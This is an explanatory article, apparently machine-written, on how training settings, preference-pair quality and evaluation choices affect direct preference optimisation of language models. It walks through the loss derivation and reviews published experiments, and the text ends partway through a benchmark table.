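# How Data Quality, Training Steps and Evaluation Affect Direct Preference Optimisation

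## How direct preference optimisation works and what can be varied

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model with a single classification loss and needs no separate reward model.

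DPO can improve a starting model or make it worse depending on the training settings, and the loss itself explains much of this variation. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of the open-weight Qwen3 family under many combinations of the learning rate and a coefficient called β. At 4 billion parameters, DPO produced a model that should beat the starting model in about 73 per cent of comparisons, but the worst combinations produced models that were worse than the starting model. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports how results changed when only β varied. It used AlpacaEval 2, a set of prompts on which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed competitor. After an adjustment for answer length, ordinary DPO won 19.2 per cent of comparisons at β = 0.01, 8.7 per cent at 0.10 and 6.6 per cent at 0.80.

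### From a preference pair to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response c and a rejected response r. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response, written π(c|x) for the chosen one, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are very small, so calculations use their natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. Adding one nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

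Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses. A frozen copy of the resulting model then serves as the reference model, π₀, against which DPO measures change. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model available for their dialogue experiment, so they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

To get from comparisons to a training signal, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward R, and that only the difference between two rewards decides how often people prefer one response to the other:

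P(c preferred to r) = σ(R(c) − R(r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 0.5. RLHF fits R to the comparisons and then looks for the language model with the highest average reward, minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of the reference model. This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each response y by e^(R(y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

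R(y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible response, and too expensive to compute. It depends only on the prompt, however, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin, m, and the DPO loss for one pair follows from it:

m = β × ( ln(π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)) − ln(π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)) )

L = −ln σ(m)

The margin is thus β times the difference between what the chosen response has gained in log-probability over the reference model and what the rejected response has gained. Training minimises the average of L over all pairs. Its gradient, which the optimiser follows downhill, is:

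∇L = −β × σ(−m) × ( ∇ ln π(c|x) − ∇ ln π(r|x) )

The bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1, close to 1 for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order and close to 0 for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model could degenerate.

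### One pair worked through

At the first step, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0. The model's implied probability of preferring the chosen response is therefore 0.5, the loss is ln 2 (about 0.693), and the gradient weight is 0.5.

When training has raised the implied preference probability to 0.9, the margin is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197, the loss is 0.105 and the weight has dropped to 0.1. This margin corresponds to a log-ratio difference of about 22 nats at β = 0.1 and about 220 at β = 0.01. If both responses are 200 tokens long and share the movement equally, 22 nats means changing the probability of a typical token by a factor of about 1.06. For 220 nats the factor is about 1.7, which makes the model very different from the reference model.

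Training may also be unable to raise the chosen response's log-probability by as much as it lowers the rejected one's. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so a chosen response that starts at −80 nats can gain at most 80 nats, while a rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit.

### The two roles of β

This arithmetic leads to the usual account of β, which is that it sets how strongly training penalises movement away from the reference model, so a smaller β permits more movement. But β also multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that at the first step the slope of the loss with respect to the log-ratio difference is exactly −β/2. Dividing β by ten therefore makes this initial slope ten times smaller, while making the target log-ratio difference ten times larger.

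Kruzhilov tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2 per cent over a twenty-fold range. The final KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values of β the model barely changed. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls below some tolerance τ. On this assumption, training never starts if β is below 2τ, and the model moves furthest from the reference when β is about 4.6τ. In his runs τ was near 0.0006, so this value of β was roughly 0.003.

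That is far below the values commonly used. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each update, hide part of the effect. The usual account therefore holds over the usual range of β, but β and the learning rate need to be tuned together.

The loss also depends on β and the log-ratio difference only through their product, so losses at different values of β are on different scales. A loss of 0.105 corresponds to a log-ratio difference of about 22 nats when β is 0.1 and 220 nats when β is 0.01. Kruzhilov shows runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence differed several-fold.

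### How the chosen response can become less likely

The margin depends only on the difference between the changes in the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. The loss is therefore the same whether the chosen response gains 11 nats and the rejected response loses 11, or the chosen response loses 10 and the rejected response loses 32, because the difference is 22 in both cases. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall of the chosen response likelihood displacement, and they produced it in about the simplest setting available, with one prompt and one-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs.

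Whether this does harm depends on where the lost probability goes. In the Llama case it went largely to variants such as "yes" in lower case, which is harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. In a larger experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. They trace the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other.

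*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses also falls on held-out test data. The fall tends to persist. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 per cent of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch (one full pass over the data) kept losing it in each of the next three. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the probabilities of both responses converge to zero.

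Some decline in the log-probability of the chosen responses is expected, though. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reference model has often already learned to imitate these responses. Their average log-ratio then approximates a negative KL divergence, which must fall as the model moves away from the reference. In their summarisation runs, answers improved at first while the chosen responses became less likely, and got worse only past a certain point. A falling chosen log-probability is therefore weak evidence by itself that a run has failed.

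They also give a small example in which very different models minimise the loss. There are three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one marking the first response as better than the second and the other marking it as worse. A model that splits its output evenly between the first two responses minimises the loss, but so does a model that always gives the third, which no annotator saw.

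### What can differ between two runs

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many variants of DPO by data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. Teams that keep the original loss still have to choose their data, optimisation settings and evaluation method.

The data comprise the responses, the labels and the number of pairs. Responses may come from the model in training (on-policy data), from other models or from people; labels may come from human annotators, a classifier or a language model. For an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and let a sentiment classifier rank them, which made six pairs per opening. For dialogue they used an existing collection of 170,000 conversations with human labels. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters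 in Data for DPO?*, derive what such choices do to the ideal result. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, the model that minimises the loss multiplies the reference probability of each response by

( frequency among chosen / frequency among rejected )^(1/β)

and rescales. A response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gets a factor of about 1,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10³⁰ at β = 0.01. The same pairs therefore define a far more extreme ideal model at the smaller β.

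Optimisation covers β, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size (how many pairs contribute to one update) and the number of updates, or steps:

steps = pairs × epochs / batch size

One epoch over 60,000 pairs at batch size 128 takes 468.75 steps, or about 469. Software differs in how it handles the incomplete last batch. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), 6,766 pairs at batch size 128 gave 52 steps per epoch and 104 for two, because the data loader dropped the remaining 110 pairs each time. The formula can also show that a setting does not suit the amount of data. Rafailov and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 150 steps, at batch size 64. With 5,000 pairs, the same settings give only 78 steps in one epoch, so training ends with the learning rate at about half the intended value. Adding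 steps does not always help, because a model can over-optimise, meaning that its loss keeps improving while its answers get worse.

Evaluation begins with held-out loss, the DPO loss on pairs kept out of training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that this loss had little relation to the quality of the answers. Their runs used seven values of β, which would obscure any such relation. The share of pairs that the model ordered correctly does not have that problem, but it was no more closely related to quality. On fixed-answer benchmarks, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, responses are checked against known solutions. For open-ended replies, researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses.

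Such judgements yield a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's response to that of a named comparator. A win rate means little without the comparator and the judge. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, human raters preferred DPO 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54 per cent of the time when the instructions asked for concision and 47 per cent when they did not, so the instructions changed which model it favoured overall. The sample had 272 comparisons, giving a margin of error of about six points either way, so noise may account for part of the gap.

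An Elo rating puts many models on one scale by fitting a number to each, so that the difference D between two ratings predicts the win probability:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Elo ratings express the Bradley-Terry model in different units. At 4 billion parameters, Mahadik and colleagues found a gap of about 295 Elo points between their best and worst settings, which gives the best an 84.5 per cent chance of beating the worst. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points. If both figures refer to the same best run, the worst run is about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it about two times in three.

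Researchers who test many configurations also need to know whether two measures rank them in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings and runs from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). If one benchmark ranks four configurations 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.6, even though a different configuration comes first on each. Normalised regret measures how much score is lost through such a mismatch. It is the gap between the best score and the selected configuration's score, divided by the gap between the best and worst scores, so it is 0 for the best configuration tested and 1 for the worst.

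Finally, every run has a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the pairs. Two teams that use the same data, settings and judge can still get different models because their seeds differ. Kruzhilov averaged his main comparisons over five seeds, whereas Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration once, so an unknown part of the differences between their configurations is due to chance.

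## Varying the chosen and the rejected response separately

A team that wants better preference pairs can improve the chosen responses, change the rejected ones, or do both. Pan and colleagues measured these options separately. They started with Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, both public collections. For each prompt, they gathered five responses from several sources, scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and used the scores to label them best, high, medium, low or worst. On UltraFeedback, the average scores for these tiers are −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the scale has no natural zero.

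Every DPO run used β = 0.1, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a batch size of 32 and two epochs, or about 288 steps on Open Assistant 2 and 2,602 on UltraFeedback. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The figures are averages over three runs with different seeds. Pan and colleagues give no measure of spread, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret.

### Changing one side at a time

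The table shows the length-controlled win rate, in per cent, for each combination.

| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Starting model | 12.7 | 12.7 |

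When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points on UltraFeedback and 5.7 on Open Assistant 2. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response moved the result by at most 2.9 and 1.7 points, respectively. Because the quality tiers are unevenly spaced, dividing by the change in reward score makes these effects easier to compare. On UltraFeedback, the effect per unit of reward score was about 2.7 points for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected response.

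Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected response has no consistent effect. That fits the Open Assistant 2 results well enough, but on UltraFeedback, better rejected responses have a small negative effect. As the rejected response improves, the win rate falls at every step, from 36.5 to 33.6, and so do the scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions.

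Training on Open Assistant 2 also lowered the IFEval score in all seven combinations, a decline not visible in the win rate. The score started at 74.3 and fell furthest, to 66.5, when the chosen responses were low-tier.

### Separating quality from the gap

Raising the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the gap between them. On UltraFeedback the average gap grew from 3.64 to 7.61 units as the chosen response went from low to best, so a wider gap could explain the gain. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback:

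| Mean chosen score | Mean rejected score | Gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Raising the chosen response's score from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points when the gap between the chosen and rejected scores was near 3.5, and raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 added 7.1 points when the gap was near 1.4.

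They also report that widening the gap from 1.34 to 3.54, with chosen quality held constant, raised the result by 4.6 points, from 28.4 to 33.0 per cent. But the chosen responses scored −3.56 in the first dataset and −2.98 in the second, so their quality was not constant. A third dataset, with a gap of 1.92, separates the two effects because it has the same rejected responses as the first and the same chosen responses as the second. Changing the chosen responses added 3.2 points, and changing the rejected ones added the other 1.4. Their conclusion that chosen quality matters more than the gap is therefore better supported than their own comparison suggests.

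A wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses may matter more when there are few pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares learning from a set of scores with learning from the same ranking spaced evenly, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible. The evenly spaced scores gave more accurate orderings, mostly in small samples and for pairs whose original scores were close. UltraFeedback has 41,633 prompts, so it is a poor test of how much the gap matters when pairs are few.

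### What the quality scores measure

These results depend on the quality of the Skywork scores. Pan and colleagues defend the scorer with a comparison on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts for which the reward model and an LLM judge ranked the responses differently. DPO worked better on the data selected by the reward model. They do not report how much better, and the comparison tests whether the scores are useful for training, not whether people would agree with them.

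They also report no response lengths for the five tiers. If the reward model favours long answers or heavy formatting, the best tier will contain more of both, and some of the gain may come from style. Length control adjusts for the length of the trained model's answers, but not for other biases that the reward model and the AlpacaEval judge may share. The tiers also don't hold the source of the responses constant, so the best tier may contain more output from particular models. The six-dataset comparison is consistent with these concerns. With identical rejected responses, a rise of 0.58 in the chosen score added 3.2 points in one case, while a rise of 3.03 added only 7.9 in another. Unless noise explains the mismatch, the average score misses something about the responses.

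The other benchmarks provide a partial check because none of them relies on a judge's preference between two answers. When the chosen response went from low to best on UltraFeedback, the score rose by 6.1 points on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 3.4 on MMLU, 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.9 on IFEval. Style alone is unlikely to explain all of these gains. Repeating the experiment with length-matched tiers would show how much of the 10.7-point gain in win rate remains.

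### What the formula for the optimum implies

Pan and colleagues support their experiments with Theorem 4.3, in which the ideal model is the reference distribution multiplied by (p/q)^(1/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. Here p and q are a response's frequencies among the chosen and the rejected responses, respectively.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1. The rejected responses come from the reference model:

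| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and rejected | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chosen | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chosen divided by rejected | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Reference times this ratio | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The last row already sums to 1, so the optimum equals the chosen distribution. The pairs containing A and C show why. With independent draws, C is chosen over A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of all pairs, and A over C in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. C is therefore the chosen response in 25/29, or 86 per cent, of the pairs that contain both. The optimum's margin between C and A is ln(2.5/0.4) = 1.83, and the logistic function of this margin is also 86 per cent.

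Pan and colleagues take this special case as a sign that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. But the limit disappears at β = 0.1, the value they used. The formula then raises each ratio to the tenth power and puts 99.98 per cent of the probability on C, although only half of the chosen responses are C. If C is the best response, the ideal model is much better than the chosen responses.

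The formula does not favour the chosen side either, because it depends only on the ratio p/q. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) examines which rejected responses would produce a given target model when the chosen responses come from the reference model. In the three-response example, a rejected distribution of about (0.77, 0.18, 0.05) again gives the optimum (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), even though the chosen responses are no better than the model's own. In principle, then, DPO can improve a model using weak chosen responses if the rejected ones are weaker still.

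Pan and colleagues give a narrower argument for why the rejected responses often matter less. If nearly all the chosen responses are C, say (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), it makes little difference which bad response is most common among the rejected ones. Rejected distributions of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) give C probabilities of 0.96 and 0.95 at β = 1. The argument depends on C being equally common in both rejected distributions. Rejected responses that resemble the chosen ones change the ratio of chosen to rejected probability for C itself.

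Real preference data also violate the assumption that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. Suppose every pair contains the same two responses, and annotators prefer the second one 80 per cent of the time. The loss is then lowest when the model's implied preference is 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. The formula gives odds of 16 to 1, because it uses only how often each response appears among the chosen and among the rejected (0.8 and 0.2 for the second response). Pan and colleagues' own pairs depart further from the assumption, since the higher-scoring response always wins and each prompt has only one pair. The loss on such a pair has no finite optimum, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Two epochs of training end long before the margin becomes extreme, so the formula is better treated as a guide to the direction of change than as a prediction of the trained model.

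### Responses that no pair contains

According to Theorem 4.1 in the same paper, which concerns coverage, a gradient descent step does not change the probability of a good response that appears in no pair. The proof assumes that training can adjust the log-ratio of each response independently.

This cannot hold exactly, even for a model that stores a separate adjustable score for each response. Suppose responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model is trained on one pair in which C is chosen and A is rejected. A step that raises C's score by 0.1 and lowers A's by 0.1 leaves B's score unchanged, but B's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.308 because the three probabilities must sum to 1.

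In a neural network all responses share the same weights, which adds a larger effect. For a small step with learning rate α, the log-probability of any response y changes by approximately

α × β × σ(−m) × ∇ ln π(y|x) · ( ∇ ln π(c|x) − ∇ ln π(r|x) )

This is zero only if the gradient for y is at right angles to the difference between the other two gradients. A response that resembles the chosen one will usually gain probability. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a similar coverage result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, but they also observe this exception. After one step on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. After a step on a whole batch, many chosen responses became less likely.

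Because responses share the model's weights, the update for one response can even reverse the direct effect of the loss on another response in the data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes runs of a modified loss on LLaMA-7B in which rejected responses became more likely because the update for the chosen response also raised their probability. The practical advice to include good responses in the data still holds, but training can also change the probability of responses that are absent from the pairs.

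The loss itself constrains uncovered responses even less. Kim and colleagues show that a model can minimise the DPO loss with any distribution over responses that never appear in the data, provided the covered ones keep the right proportions. For covered responses, their theory compares a response's true win rate against its partners in the data with the win rate that the current model implies. If the true rate is higher, training raises the response's probability. At the start of training, the implied rate is one half for every response, so a good response paired only with better ones will become less likely.

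To study quality without the complication of similar responses, one analysis uses a model that predicts a number from a linear function of its input and adds Gaussian noise. The reward is minus the squared error. If the model repeatedly generates pairs and trains to the optimum on them, the error after t rounds is β / (β + 2ts²) times its original value, where s is the initial standard deviation of the noise. With β = 0.1 and s = 1, one round leaves about 5 per cent of the error.

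They then replace one response in each pair with the best of K samples. When the model is far from the target, this makes the loss surface more sharply curved, which speeds up learning. Near the target, it reduces the curvature by at least a quarter. Their claim of a stronger gradient rests on an upper bound, so it does not show that the actual gradient grows.

They also tried better sampling on the Tulu model that Pan and colleagues used. Replacing UltraFeedback's chosen responses with the highest-scoring of the model's own samples produced a model that beat ordinary DPO in 52.7 per cent of comparisons. After a second round, the model beat the first-round model in 52.1 per cent of comparisons and ordinary DPO in 58.6 per cent. Distinguishing 52.7 per cent from an even split takes about 1,300 comparisons, so the two-round result is more persuasive, although that model also received more training.

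### Rejected responses from the model itself

Pan and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.5) that DPO comes close to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses if training keeps those responses fixed and draws a new rejected response from the current model at every step. Because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1, the average of ∇ ln π(r|x) over the model's own samples is zero. While the margins m are small, the weight σ(−m) is close to one half for every pair, so the rejected term cancels on average. This leaves β/2 times the SFT gradient, plus a small penalty on KL divergence from the reference model.

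This is exact at the first step, because every margin is 0. It becomes less accurate as training proceeds, because the proof replaces σ(−m) with 1/2 − m/4. When the implied preference reaches 0.9, the true weight is 0.1, but the approximation gives −0.05, which has the wrong sign.

The two methods performed similarly in their experiment. The win rate on Open Assistant 2 was 18.7 per cent for further SFT and 19.0 per cent for online DPO, and on UltraFeedback it was 35.8 and 37.6 per cent. Online DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across both datasets and all five benchmarks. SFT used twice the learning rate of online DPO, so the comparison is not a pure test of the theorem.

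On UltraFeedback, SFT on the best responses achieved nearly all of DPO's gain in win rate without using any rejected responses. It reached 35.8 per cent, against 36.5 for DPO on best/worst pairs. The rejected responses appear to have helped more on other measures. DPO scored 64.8 on MMLU against 61.6 for SFT, 77.4 on IFEval against 74.1, and 62.2 on TruthfulQA against 57.1.

Pan and colleagues' last experiment mixed on-policy data into fixed pairs. For 10 or 20 per cent of the UltraFeedback prompts, the starting model generated eight responses and the reward model picked the best. With best-tier chosen responses, the win rate rose from 34.5 per cent to 39.4 per cent at the 10 per cent share and 39.2 per cent at the 20 per cent share. GSM8K scores rose from 80.8 to 82.2 and 81.9 respectively, while TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points. With weaker chosen responses, the win rate rose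 from 25.8 per cent to 27.7 and 27.4 per cent. They infer that on-policy data amplify the benefit of good data but cannot make up for bad data.

The weak-data gain is probably smaller than it looks. The baseline of 25.8 matches the result for low/worst pairs, but the chosen score listed for it, −4.18, is that of the medium tier. Medium/worst pairs scored 26.7, and if that is the correct baseline, the gain is at most 1.0 point.

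The cause of the 4.9-point gain on good data is also unclear, because the paper's algorithm and its description of the datasets conflict. In the algorithm, a generated response that outscores the chosen one replaces it, and the old chosen response becomes the rejected one. According to the dataset description, the chosen responses stayed the same. If the algorithm is right, the mixture also improved the chosen responses. If the description is right, replacing a tenth of the rejected responses added more points than moving all of them from high to worst, which had added only 2.9. The source of a rejected response would then matter more than its score.

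### Experiments where the rejected response matters

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a much larger effect of the rejected response. They generated 200 responses per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and selected responses at seven positions in the distribution of reward scores, from the minimum to the maximum. They trained each model on all 21 pairings of these positions, for a total of 84 runs. With the chosen response fixed at two standard deviations above the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 48.18 per cent when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean, and 34.63 per cent when it was one standard deviation above.

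The 13.6-point difference is compatible with Pan and colleagues' theory, because DPO can learn little from chosen and rejected responses that are nearly alike. Beyond a certain gap, worse rejected responses stopped helping. Xiao and colleagues got better results from rejected responses two standard deviations below the mean than from the worst of the 200, even though pairing the best response with the worst produced the lowest training loss. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, likewise reports an average benchmark score 1.29 points higher with moderate gaps than with small ones, and 5.42 points higher than with large ones. Selecting pairs by their gap can change which prompts remain, so part of these differences may come from the prompts.

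In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the view that rejected responses matter little. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems, first by imitating GPT-4o's solutions and then with DPO on 24,248 pairs. The chosen responses were always verified GPT-4o solutions, and every rejected response failed at least one unit test. Only the model that wrote the rejected responses varied. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own failed responses with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate on 5,000 new problems from 59.73 to 63.28 per cent. Smaller models supplied better rejected responses in all 18 combinations tested on code.

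The content of the rejected responses contributed to the gain. When Cai and colleagues replaced them with gibberish of the same length, the 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter models did little better than with further SFT on the chosen responses. Real rejected code attached to the wrong prompts beat gibberish at every model size, by up to 1.28 points. Code with its tokens shuffled also beat gibberish, by up to 0.73 points.

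They also varied the rejected responses within a single source. From eight candidates per prompt, they selected responses that were likely or unlikely under the reference model, and kept only prompts where the selected responses passed the same share of unit tests and had similar lengths. For a 1.5-billion-parameter source, the unlikely responses gave 63.14 per cent and the likely ones 61.88. A score for correctness would not have distinguished the two sets. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) objects more generally that external scores treat quality as a property of the data alone, regardless of the model being trained. Here, the usefulness of a rejected response could depend on how likely it already was under the reference model.

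## Improving a model with pairs weaker than its own output

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report that a model can improve by training on pairs in which both responses are worse than its own. If so, small, cheap models could write the training data for larger ones. Pan and colleagues, however, think it unreasonable to expect DPO to produce responses much better than the chosen ones.

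They write μ(x, y) for the utility of response y to prompt x, which can stand for human preference or any other quantity worth raising. According to the delta learning hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs, with μ(x, c) greater than μ(x, r), that meet two conditions:

- **Low absolute utility:** the chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it harms the model or at best does not help.
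- **Extrapolated gain:** preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen response.

The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses in the pair. The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a positive delta may not always help.

### Tests on Llama models

Geng and colleagues removed all responses in UltraFeedback from models with an Elo rating above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They then trained two stronger models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (rated 1,103) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1,176), on the remaining data. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

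| Training | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The same chosen responses harmed both models under SFT and helped both under DPO. However, they were not clearly weaker than the 3B model's own responses. The best remaining source, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1,091, which corresponds to a 48 per cent win rate against Llama 3B. The chosen response for each prompt was also the one GPT-4 had scored highest, so some may have been better than anything Llama would have written.

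In the next experiment, Llama 8B answered 50,000 prompts by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. These answers were the chosen responses, and Llama 3B's answers were the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. When the 3B model's answers were the chosen ones, DPO lowered the 8B model's average to 63.2.

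In a third experiment, Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold section headings in a response. They produced 16,384 training examples with exact numbers of headings and used them to train Llama 3B, which normally averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
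| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings reduced the number of headings in the model's output, but training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number almost fourteenfold. In one example, the preference-trained model put nearly every word in bold. This is a great success by the chosen definition of utility, although no reader would want the result. SFT could also overshoot, as training on responses with nine headings produced an average of 24.6.

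### Small gains and noise

The heading counts are too far apart for chance to explain them, but chance could explain the 8B model's gains of 0.6 and 0.4 points. Benchmarks range from 164 problems in the coding test HumanEval+ to about 14,000 questions in MMLU. With the usual benchmark sizes, the standard error of an eight-benchmark average is about 0.55 points by a rough calculation. Two models that answer the same questions tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, which makes the estimated difference between their scores more precise. If their results have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points.

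On this estimate, the gain of 0.4 is one standard error and the gain of 0.6 is one and a half, so neither is distinguishable from zero. The 3B model's gain of 1.2 points is about three standard errors. The 1.1-point difference between preferring the 8B model's own answers and preferring the weaker model's is also about three. The evidence that the direction of the preference matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that the 8B model improved.

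This calculation covers only variation from the choice of questions. Training with another seed would add more, and Geng and colleagues report neither the number of seeds nor error bars for these three experiments. They also tried eight combinations of learning rate and β for each DPO comparison. In the experiment with the model's own answers, they chose the combination by GSM8K score alone, so the other seven benchmarks did not affect the choice. Six of those seven improved, though more than half of the net gain across the seven came from IFEval.

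### Replacing the Tülu 3 data

The largest test used Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, and the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model that Pan and colleagues trained. In the original recipe, strong models of up to 72 billion parameters respond to about 271,000 prompts, and scoring the responses with GPT-4o costs roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one. The larger model's response always counted as the better one, so the responses didn't need scoring. Removing duplicate prompts left 264,806 pairs, and generating the data took about 6 per cent of the original computation.

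GPT-4o rated the new chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data, but models trained on the two datasets performed about equally well on eleven benchmarks. The table shows six of these. MATH consists of competition problems, and DROP tests reasoning over a passage of text.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Qwen 3B itself | DPO on Qwen pairs | DPO on Tülu 3 pairs |
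|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
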